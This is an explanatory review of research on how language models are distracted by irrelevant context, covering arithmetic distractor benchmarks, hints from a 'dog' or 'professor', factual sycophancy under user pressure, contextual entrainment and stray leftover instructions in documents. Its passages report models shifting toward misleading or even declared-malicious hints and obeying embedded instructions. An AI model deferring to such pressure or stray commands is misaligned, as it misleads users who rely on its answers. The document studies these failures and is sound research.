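# Do more capable AI models resist irrelevant context on hard tasks as well as on easy ones?

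## What distraction by irrelevant context is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer by continuing the text they receive. That text often includes material the question doesn't need, such as an unrelated number, somebody's guess, or a document that a search tool returned by mistake. This material is a distractor if it is irrelevant to the correct answer but may change the model's answer. A model's distractibility is how much worse its answers get when someone adds distractors to an otherwise unchanged task.

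Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC from school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and she wants a year's supply. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly answered that she will spend $48 on six bars. The researchers then added a sentence about Maria's neighbour, who buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, and Codex got the cost of the soap wrong under each of three ways of prompting. When prompted to reason step by step, it multiplied $8 by twelve and answered $96, as though a bar lasted one month. When prompted to solve smaller sub-questions first, it used the neighbour's ten months to calculate Maria's purchases and answered $960. When prompted to write a short program, it got 192. Only the $960 answer uses the neighbour's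 number, so the added sentence led to errors even when its number wasn't used in the calculation.

### Four kinds of distractor

The neighbour's ten months are an irrelevant number. Shi and colleagues varied such sentences systematically. With step-by-step prompts, Codex solved 80.7% of problems when the added sentence was off-topic but 63.1% when it was on-topic. Even when a task involves little calculation, an irrelevant number can pull a numerical estimate towards it. Psychologists call such a number an anchor.

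A misleading hint works differently because it suggests an answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to the end of multiple-choice questions, and in other runs replaced the dog with a friend or a professor. The dog's opinion is strictly a distractor, but a professor's might be evidence, so a model that gives it some weight is not clearly making a mistake.

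Whole passages can distract models too. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called NoisyBench from eleven existing test sets. They gave models each question in four forms: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative, which is a passage written to look useful for the question without helping to answer it.

Another kind of irrelevant context is stray text that reads like an instruction. Documents often contain leftovers from the work that produced them, such as an editor's "(revise this paragraph)" or the software menu line "Output as JSON". A model asked to translate the document may follow the leftover instruction instead. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted three such fragments, drawn from a pool of more than 40, into every text of their benchmark, DistractionIF. These fragments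 differ from prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a text to hijack the model, because they are not meant as an attack. Skill at following instructions helps with most tasks, but it may also cause a capable model to follow these fragments.

### The same task with and without the distractor

A model that fails a problem containing irrelevant context might have failed it without that context too. Studies therefore use a paired design, testing the same model on the same task twice and changing only the surrounding material. Psychologists have long used this approach in tests such as the flanker task, where a person responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores its neighbours, which sometimes call for the same response and sometimes for the opposite one. When *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave language models 32 such rows, accuracy was near perfect on matching rows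 and about 40–60% on conflicting ones, where people typically reach 93–96%. *CogBattery* (2026) includes the related Stroop task, which asks for the colour a word appears in, even when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while that of humans fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) showed a smaller excess of answers that simply repeated the word.

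Cognitive load theory, from psychology, separates intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) applied this distinction to models in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They kept each target problem fixed and changed the number, similarity or order of the statements around it.

The design requires the added material to be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences they added did not change the solutions. Where that check is weak, what looks like distraction may be a reasonable reading of an unclear question.

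### How large is a drop?

A paired test measures clean accuracy, the share of tasks a model answers correctly without distractors, and distracted accuracy, the share it answers correctly when distractors are added to the same tasks. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus distracted accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. With step-by-step prompts, Codex's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4% on GSM-IC, an absolute drop of 22.6 points and a relative drop of 24%.

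GSM-IC also has a stricter score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers it correctly with every distractor in the sample. Codex solved 6% of the problems by this measure, although its average accuracy over the same answers was 72.4%. The average reflects the effect of a typical irrelevant sentence, so it doesn't show that Codex failed nearly every problem with at least one distractor.

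Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced the second well-known test, GSM-NoOp, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). It adds seemingly relevant clauses to math problems without changing the answers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

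| Test and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Distracted accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, Codex | 95.0 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 24% |
| GSM-IC, text-davinci-003 | 80.0 | 68.4 | 11.6 | 15% |
| GSM-NoOp, o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |
| GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| GSM-NoOp, Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| GSM-NoOp, Gemma-2B | 8.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 43% |

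A ranking of models can reverse depending on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of clean accuracy. GPT-4o lost nine times as many points as Gemma-2B, but Gemma-2B lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. Gemma-2B is a small model that could hardly do the problems even without distraction, so it had few points to lose. It is not always clear which measure a report uses. The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" on GSM-NoOp is Phi-3-mini's loss in percentage points from the original school problems, and its relative drop from that baseline was about 78%. The less distractible model is also not always the better one to use. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 lost half as many points as Codex on GSM-IC but still solved fewer of the distracted problems. Guo and colleagues use a different measure, the shift in an answer's log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is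 the answer's probability.

### From the early results to current models

Shi and colleagues found remedies that reduced distraction but didn't eliminate it. Telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy on problems with irrelevant context from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues were more pessimistic. Before each GSM-NoOp problem, they showed models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different values and no misleading clause. Some weaker models improved considerably, but for several others accuracy stayed within its usual range. The researchers concluded that models match a problem to solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning about what the problem means.

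Stronger models have since lost most of this weakness on school arithmetic. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 with the hardest distractors in GSM-IC, which share the problem's topic, overlap with its names and use numbers of similar size. Accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) added irrelevant sentences to the 100 school problems from which Mirzadeh and colleagues had made their templates. o4-mini scored 98.0% on the clean problems and 96.6% with the added sentences, in an average that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Gemini-2.5-flash's score did not fall. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%, but phi4-mini, the weakest of the four models on clean problems at 72.3%, stayed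 level, so a model's rank on clean problems did not predict whether it would be distracted.

However, as Golsefid made contradictory instructions more explicit, from mild suggestions to false system commands, each of the four models at some point fell below 80% of its clean accuracy.

It is now unclear how much of the older accuracy loss was caused by distraction. Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses in the same style, then tested Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o on them. Across all the clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then audited the clauses and judged only 117 of 945 truly irrelevant. On those 117, the models lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

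GPT-4o's result matters most because that model had not changed since the original study. Its large drop seems to have come mainly from clauses that a careful reader might also have taken into account. The kiwi problem is arguably one of them, since a reader could assume that the small fruit are mentioned because they count for less. However, a second auditor kept 36% of the clauses while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is itself uncertain, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points. The doubt also does not apply to GSM-IC in the same way, because nobody could reasonably think that a neighbour's shampoo affects the price of Maria's soap, and Codex was still distracted by it.

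### What counts as a hard task and as a more capable model

All these problems are easy for current models, and we can infer little from the results about difficult work without a measurable definition of difficulty. Studies measure difficulty in three ways, always on the task without distractors.

The most direct measure of difficulty is the number of reasoning steps. Shi and colleagues counted the sentences in each problem's standard answer, which gave two to seven steps, and the synthetic benchmark GSM-DC sets the number in advance. The second measure is clean accuracy, which depends on the model as well as the task. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened school problems by adding two clauses that affect the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 37.5%, while o1-preview's rose from 92.7% to 94.0%. The longer problems were therefore harder for both models if difficulty is measured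 by number of clauses, but only for Phi-3-mini if it is measured by clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues refine this second measure for individual questions by sampling hundreds of answers without a hint and recording how often each option comes up.

The third measure is how much a model typically writes before it answers, on the assumption that harder problems lead to longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues observed that adding distractors to a trivial counting question lengthened the reasoning, although the question itself had not changed. Measuring length on the version with distractors would therefore confuse distraction with difficulty.

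Capability, meaning general task performance, can also increase in several ways. A developer can build a larger model, and Su and colleagues compare Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. A developer can also change the training. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback to follow instructions better, and developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Finally, a model that has already been trained can reason for longer. Gema and colleagues study this both by prescribing a reasoning budget and by letting the model determine the length. The two methods may give different results, because a model instructed to use its whole budget may keep reasoning after it has found the answer.

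Comparisons between commercial products usually mix these routes. If o3 ignores a sentence that misled Codex, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the reason is size, training or reasoning length. Su and colleagues partly avoid this problem by turning the "thinking" mode of some models on and off while keeping size the same.

### Three possible answers

Gains in capability might reduce distraction uniformly. Whatever lets a model ignore Maria's neighbour would then also let it ignore a stray figure in an engineering calculation, and the drop should shrink about as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

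Alternatively, the gains may be confined to easy tasks. A strong model may assign such a high probability to $48 that no extra sentence changes its answer. If so, the near-perfect scores on GSM-IC reflect easy arithmetic more than an ability to ignore irrelevant context, and the same kind of sentence should reduce accuracy again on tasks where clean accuracy is low.

Another possibility is that the outcome depends on the kind of distractor. A more capable model might ignore irrelevant numbers at every level of difficulty but still obey a leftover instruction such as "Output as JSON" more readily than a small model does. That would be inverse scaling, in which performance falls as model size or reasoning length grows. A test that used only irrelevant numbers would not detect it.

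## Why the same influence costs little on easy tasks and much on uncertain ones

A strong model may ignore Maria's neighbour only because it is almost certain that the soap costs $48. That certainty can protect its answer even if the distractor influences it as much as it would influence an unsure model. The same influence changes a probability of 60% by many more percentage points than a probability of 99%, so comparing the two cases requires a scale with no upper or lower limit.

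### Log-odds and the ceiling effect

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An answer with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The log-odds are −2.2 at 10%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds by 2.3, almost six times as much as moving from 50% to 60%.

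A log-odds shift is an answer's log-odds with a distractor or hint minus its log-odds without one. Adding a shift to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a shift of −1.5 divides them by about 4.5 wherever they start. Odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 22 to 1, a change few people would notice in a list of test scores. This is a ceiling effect, in which a real influence looks small because accuracy is already close to 100%.

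Psychologists face the same problem when they study people, who tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two earlier experiments. In probabilities, the effect of repetition was usually largest for ambiguous statements, as though knowledge made people resistant to it. On the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the probability range much as log-odds do, the same effect could be constant for all statements.

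### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues looked for a constant shift in three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they chose 800 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and made one of the four options in each question the target of the hint. They picked the question-target pairs so that the model's probability of choosing the target without a hint ranged roughly evenly from 0 to 1, regardless of whether the target was correct. They then ran every question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of the three hints (200 times for SmolLM3). The model reasoned freely before each answer, and they estimated its probability of choosing the target from the share of runs in which it did.

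The researchers describe the effect of a hint as an exponential tilt. Let π(j) be the probability of answer j without a hint, and let the hint name answer i. The probabilities with the hint are then proportional to

π(j) · e^Δ if j is the hinted answer i, and π(j) for every other answer,

where Δ = α + η.

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The tilt raises the hinted answer's log-odds by exactly Δ and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged. The term α is the strength of the source, such as a professor, and η is the susceptibility of the question and target. When the researchers fitted Δ separately for each question and source, the tilt removed 95–99% of the average difference between the answer distributions with and without the hint.

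The mean shift was roughly constant for starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because η averaged about zero at each of them. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since η could be larger for some starting probabilities than for others, which would allow hints to work better on unsure models. A regression slope of 1 would mean a perfectly constant shift, and the nine slopes, one for each model and source, lay between 0.92 and 1.09. The clearest departure was in Qwen, where the mean shift from the dog and friend hints rose by about 0.4 between starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers chose this range after seeing the curves, so the flatness is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

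These shifts are large. Over all 800 pairs, the dog's opinion moved the target's log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, while the professor's opinion moved them by 3.86 and 3.42. The friend's opinion had nearly the same effect as the dog's. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds by 11, which would raise an option's probability from 10% to 55%, from 50% to 92%, or from 90% to 99%.

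The size of the shift varied widely between questions. The dog shifts had a standard deviation of 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, part of which is sampling noise. In Qwen, a shift one standard deviation below the mean would raise a 50% option to 77%, and a shift one standard deviation above the mean would raise it to 97%. Questions with larger dog shifts also tended to have larger friend shifts (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89), so much of this variation comes from the question rather than the source.

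The measurements are less informative when the model is nearly certain. If all 500 runs choose the target, its estimated log-odds are 6.9, and no hint can push the estimate higher. An option that the model already chose in 495 runs starts at 4.5, so the largest measurable shift is 2.4, well below the professor's average shift in Qwen. Guo and colleagues simulated a constant shift with the same number of runs, and their simulated curves also bent at both ends.

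Training may explain why the shift is so even. Suppose a developer rewards a model by R whenever it picks the hinted answer, and penalises it with weight β for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The model then does best by adding R/β, on every question, to the log-odds that the earlier model gave the hinted answer when shown the same hint. The researchers trained a small network on 800 artificial questions with R = 1 and β = 0.6, which gives an ideal addition of 1.67. They rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. After training, the uninformative source also produced a substantial positive shift. The mean response to it was again roughly level in the middle and fell near certainty. The researchers could calculate this network's probabilities exactly, so this fall need not be a measurement artefact. They did not have the training records of Qwen,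 Gemma or SmolLM3, so whether such rewards caused the effect in those models is unknown.

### Sources declared to be inaccurate

Since a professor's opinion may be real evidence, Guo and colleagues also told Qwen and Gemma how reliable a source was. The source was an "independent predictor" that was correct with a stated probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, a model that treats this description as true should shift the log-odds of the predicted answer by log(3r/(1−r)). The shift should be zero at r = 25%, where the predictor is no better than a random guess, and negative below that.

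At a declared accuracy of 25%, the mean shift was 1.59 in Gemma and 2.70 in Qwen. A declared accuracy of 0% means the predicted answer must be wrong, yet both models still moved towards it, Gemma by 1.72 and Qwen by 2.00. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the shift grew by only 0.40 in Gemma and 1.46 in Qwen.

The models could move away from a named answer when the prompt explicitly rejected it. After "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the mean shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But they failed to infer from a low accuracy figure that they should do the same. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" produced a mean shift of about +0.44 in both models. When the researchers placed hints in a mock web excerpt and warned the models not to rely on it, the shifts shrank by 1 to 2 units but stayed positive.

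### A worked example with two options

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Each task has two options, and a misleading hint always lowers the correct answer's log-odds by 1.5. The right half of the table shows the same tasks after a capability gain adds 3 to the model's own log-odds on each one, while the hint stays just as strong.

| Original clean accuracy | With hint | Drop (points) | Clean accuracy after the gain | With hint | Drop (points) |
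|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 3 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 25% | 35 | 97% | 87% | 10 |
| 10% | 2% | 8 | 69% | 33% | 36 |
| 5% | 1% | 4 | 51% | 19% | 32 |

Before the gain, the hint lowers accuracy by 3 points on the easiest task and 35 on the uncertain one. It also has little effect on the two hardest tasks, because a model that already favours the wrong option gets few answers right even without the hint. A shift of 1.5 lowers accuracy most, from 68% to 32%, when the model slightly favours the correct answer beforehand.

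After the gain, the drop on the 60% task shrinks from 35 points to 10, even though the shift is still 1.5. Someone who tested only that task might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to resist hints. The largest losses are now on the tasks that started at 10% and 5%. These tasks were out of reach before the gain, so people might only now begin to use the model for them.

The example assumes that capability adds the same amount of log-odds everywhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related assumption to compare 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It sets the log-odds of a model's score equal to the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that varies between benchmarks. The same gain in capability therefore adds more log-odds on some benchmarks than on others. The researchers also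 acknowledge that one number cannot fully represent what a model can do. Claude models, for instance, scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark. A real gain would therefore vary more across tasks than the uniform 3 units in the table.

### Why the measures can disagree

In the left half of the table, the log-odds shift is the same in every row, and the absolute drop is largest at 60% clean accuracy. The relative drop grows as clean accuracy falls. It is 3% on the easiest task, 58% on the uncertain one and 76% on the task that starts at 10%, and it approaches 78% as clean accuracy approaches zero.

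The same disagreement occurs with real models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with synonyms and tested 23 models on both versions. Rewording a question does not add a distractor, but the scores allow the same calculation.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Reworded accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Change in log-odds of average accuracy |
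|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 11.3% | −0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 56.3 | 9.7 | 14.7% | −0.41 |

Both models drop by the same number of percentage points, but Qwen3-4B looks more fragile by relative drop and GPT-OSS-120b by log-odds. Of the three measures, the log-odds shift comes closest to measuring the strength of an influence independently of how well the model did without it.

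However, the log-odds shift is only reliable for that purpose if researchers measure it question by question. Suppose half the questions in a test start at 99% accuracy and half at 10%, and a hint lowers the log-odds of a correct answer to each by 1.5. Average accuracy falls from 54.5% to 49.0%, but the log-odds of that average fall by only 0.22. The values for GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-4B come from averages, so they may be distorted in the same way. Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of runs of each question to measure the shift for each one separately.

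Weak models can also look robust when the drop is measured in percentage points, as Gemma-2B did on GSM-NoOp. Llama-3.2-1B answered 25.7% of the original MMLU questions correctly, about what random guessing would give, and lost 0.9 points when the questions were reworded. Llama-3.3-70B started at 80.4% and lost 9.3 points.

### How far a constant shift can be trusted

Guo and colleagues tested models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters because running larger ones hundreds of times per question was too expensive. They used only multiple-choice questions and hints that name an answer. In the 99% row of the worked example, the wrong option starts at 1%, which is outside the range in which they found a flat mean. They also did not test how the shift changes with capability, and the example holds the shift at 1.5.

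Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They showed models a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem, attributed either to the user or to a tool such as a calculator, and measured how strongly each model preferred that answer to the correct one before and after seeing the proposal. Their formula multiplies the original preference, in log-odds, by a weight and adds a push from the proposal to give the final preference. If the proposal only shifted the preference by a constant amount, the weight would be 1. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models tested on arithmetic, so the original preference counted for less once a model had seen another answer.

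A weight below 1 removes much of the protection that certainty provides. With a weight of 0.4 and the same push of 1.5, the 99% task in the worked example would fall to 58% instead of 96%. Kawada and Kellis observed losses of that size. On problems that the models otherwise always solved, a wrong value close to the right one reduced accuracy to 41%.

The two results may be compatible, because Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities of the possible answers directly, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the model had reasoned at length. The weight also depended on the source of the proposed answer. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when the source was a user, which is closer to the dog and professor hints, and 0.00 to 0.44 when it was a tool. Even so, the ceiling effect does not seem to reliably protect a model that receives a wrong calculator result.

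In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) studied whether the shift itself shrinks as models improve. They gave two-option questions, like the one in the worked example, to 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, and added pressure towards the wrong option, such as a user's stated belief or an expert's opinion. They kept only questions on which the model favoured the correct answer without pressure. A model's answer flips when the pressure shifts its log-odds by more than its initial margin, so a model can become more robust either by starting with a larger margin or by shifting less.

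Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced flips mainly by raising the margin. Across matched pairs of models, flips fell from 23.3% to 16.3% and the median margin rose by 10.75 units. Pressure shifted the tuned models' log-odds more in absolute terms, but those log-odds were also spread much more widely. Relative to that spread, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far pressure moved tuned and untuned models.

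Model size had a more mixed effect. From the smallest to the largest instruction-tuned model in each family, the median margin grew by 7.68 units and the shift shrank by 1.44, so these models became more resistant, but their confidence increased far more. In models without instruction tuning, the margin grew by 2.88 and the shift also grew slightly, by 0.85. Their flip rates showed no clear relationship with size, although the larger model still favoured the correct answer more strongly under pressure in 81% of comparisons.

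## What larger models learn to ignore and what they copy more

A larger model may be more certain of the right answer than a smaller one and also more influenced by a distractor. De Marez and colleagues found this to a small degree in models without instruction tuning. The pattern is clearer in experiments that put a single word or sentence before a simple question, where false statements influence larger models less but irrelevant words influence them more.

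### Contextual entrainment

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so raising one token's logit by 2.3 relative to another's multiplies that ratio by about ten.

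In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a token's logit rises once the token has appeared in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which a model should continue with "Berlin". Putting the word "Calculator." before the sentence makes the model more likely to continue with "Calculator".

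Niu and colleagues observed the effect in all five models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Without the added text, the distracting tokens typically had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and adding it could multiply these by 10 to 100. Even so, the answer rarely changes. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital after reading about another country's, the distracting capital's average rank among all tokens rose from 1,757 to 38, but the correct capital still ranked first.

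Added text can even help, since text that doesn't contain the answer may still make clear what kind of answer the question needs. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before the prompt, the top continuations shifted to words such as "Spanish".

### Opposite trends with size

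Kukreja and colleagues measured how entrainment changes with size in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put four kinds of text before factual questions and recorded how much each text raised the logit of a distracting word in it, such as "Munich" or "warm". They fitted a power law to this increase, boost = a · N^b, where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that larger models copy the word less.

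| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Exponent b | Boost in the smallest model | Boost in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | −0.330 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related fact ("The capital of France is Paris.") | −0.135 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant sentence ("The water is warm.") | +0.091 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word ("Calculator.") | +0.217 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

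According to these exponents, a model with ten times as many parameters boosts the false answer about half as much, but the random word about 1.6 times as much. The kind of context with the strongest effect also changes, from the false statement in the smallest model to the irrelevant sentence in the largest. Six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same split between shrinking and growing effects, with exponents of −0.258, −0.089, +0.078 and +0.156.

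The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at picking up and repeating patterns from their input and at rejecting text that conflicts with what they know. A false claim about Germany's capital triggers both abilities, but the word "Calculator" contains no claim for a model to reject. This explanation fits the four exponents, but the researchers did not test it directly.

More copying does not mean more wrong answers here. In the smallest Cerebras model, the random word reduced the correct answer's lead over the distracting word from 6.27 to 5.54 logits. In the largest, it reduced the lead from 10.42 to 8.24. The drop was about three times as large in the larger model, but its lead was still bigger because its knowledge had improved even more. With the false statement, the smallest model favoured the false answer (such as "Munich") by 5.53 logits on average, and only the largest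 of the seven models favoured the correct answer, by 1.03.

Kukreja and colleagues did not vary question difficulty across the four kinds of text, and every question asked for a single well-known fact. The growing pull of a random word might no longer be harmless on harder questions, where a larger model gains less certainty, but their data cannot confirm this.

The results are also hard to extend to current systems. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are base models, without instruction tuning or training to reason at length. The largest has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The upward trends may not continue in larger models. In Cerebras-GPT, the boost from irrelevant sentences was 4.67 at 2.7 billion parameters and 4.61 at 13 billion, so nearly all of the growth was among the smaller models.

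### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Copying explains why "Calculator" gains, but not why "Berlin" would lose. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant text also slightly lowered the correct token's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned one. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause inside five base models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their main example, the sentence "Computers are useful." lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although it names no other city.

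The sentence doesn't seem to disrupt the models' knowledge of Germany, because the information they attach to the word "Germany" stayed effectively the same. The researchers also examined attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the model's internal state at the point where it predicts the next token. Some heads copied words such as "Computers" to that point. The heads that normally find an answer in the context gave the irrelevant text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for a correct answer stated in the context.

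The loss appeared in another group, which the researchers call intrusion heads. These heads attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer than they would without it. The researchers split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else, including the question. The first part promoted words like "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the second part contributed less, so the distractor weakens the connection between the question and the correct answer.

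To test whether these heads matter for real tasks, the researchers blocked about ten of them, roughly 1% of each model's heads, from reading the context. They chose the heads using factual questions, then blocked the same ones on two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of questions about documents. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over the four tasks. On GSM-IC, the test with Maria's soap, Llama-3.1-8B solved 64% of problems without distractors, 47% with them, and 59% with distractors and the heads blocked. Blocking twenty heads, including some that the models need for reading useful context, recovered only about 30% of the loss.

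The explanation fits some models better than others. On factual questions, the block made the right answer more likely in Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. It made no clear difference in Qwen2.5-7B, and it slightly hurt Llama-3.1-8B when the irrelevant text was long. The block also does not detect which text is irrelevant, so someone has to mark the part of the prompt that the heads should not read.

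Niu and colleagues earlier found 36 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that drive word copying on questions about capitals. None of them is among the model's 20 strongest intrusion heads, which suggests that copying a distractor and losing support for the answer are partly separate processes. The evidence is weak, though, because random sets of 36 and 20 heads would share less than one head on average.

Kukreja and colleagues also gave GSM-IC to some larger models and checked whether the first token of each answer was right.

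| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Distracted accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8 | 63.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.8 | 81.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.0 | 84.0 | 6.0 |

The largest model was much better at the problems than the smallest, but it lost slightly more points to the distractors, even though a ceiling effect should have made its loss look smaller. Greater size improved these models' arithmetic but did not obviously help them ignore irrelevant sentences. Every model was given the same easy problems, so the comparison tests the effect of capability, not difficulty.

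### Stray instructions in a document

A leftover instruction such as "Output as JSON" can make a model more likely to repeat its words, and the model may also follow it. Su and colleagues built the DistractionIF benchmark from such instructions. Each text contains three, written to look like side remarks, notes or forwarded messages. The main task may be to translate the text, extract names and dates from it or turn it into a table. It appears in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt, where companies put standing instructions for a model.

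Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items and five yes-or-no questions for marking each one. The questions cover whether the model completed the main task, ignored each of the three fragments and kept to the right format. GPT-4o answered them for every output, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgments for each model in a representative selection. An output passes only if it meets all five criteria.

Without reasoning, Qwen3's average pass rate fell from 65.97% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. The decline appeared in all three positions of the main task. An answer must meet all five criteria to pass, which makes the decline look steeper than the change in any single criterion. If the criteria were equally hard and independent of each other, the smallest model would meet each one 92% of the time and the largest 82%. The largest model may therefore resist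 most fragments even though it fails most items.

Leading commercial models generally did better than the large Qwen3 models, though none resisted the fragments completely. The decline appeared in one model family in one mode, so it doesn't show that every more capable model is more distractible.

Turning on Qwen3's reasoning lowered pass rates in dense models of up to about 32 billion parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. It raised pass rates in three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have 30, 80 and 235 billion in total. Su and colleagues warn that they cannot fully separate the effect of this design from that of size, because Qwen3 has no dense models as large as the biggest mixture-of-experts ones. But total size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since reasoning helped the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts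 model and hurt dense models of about the same size. Letting a model reason more can also reduce accuracy on other kinds of task.

### Do small models resist the instructions or miss them?

A small model could pass because it understands that the fragments are part of the document, or because it never recognises them as instructions. Some fragments in the pool call for verse, configuration files or the style of a science-fiction writer, and a tiny model might attempt these too poorly for GPT-4o to notice.

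Su and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They measured the perplexity of two sets of answers for Qwen3 models of different sizes: correct answers from Gemini 3 Pro, and 131 failed answers from the largest Qwen3 model. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The failed answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that limited capacity makes small models assign low probability to these distracted answers.

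This comparison has two weaknesses. A large Qwen3 model wrote all the failed answers, and other large Qwen3 models may assign low perplexity to its writing whatever it contains. Perplexity also tends to fall for most texts as models grow, which can bring the two values closer together even if larger models handle stray instructions no differently. Every model still assigned lower perplexity to the correct answers on average.

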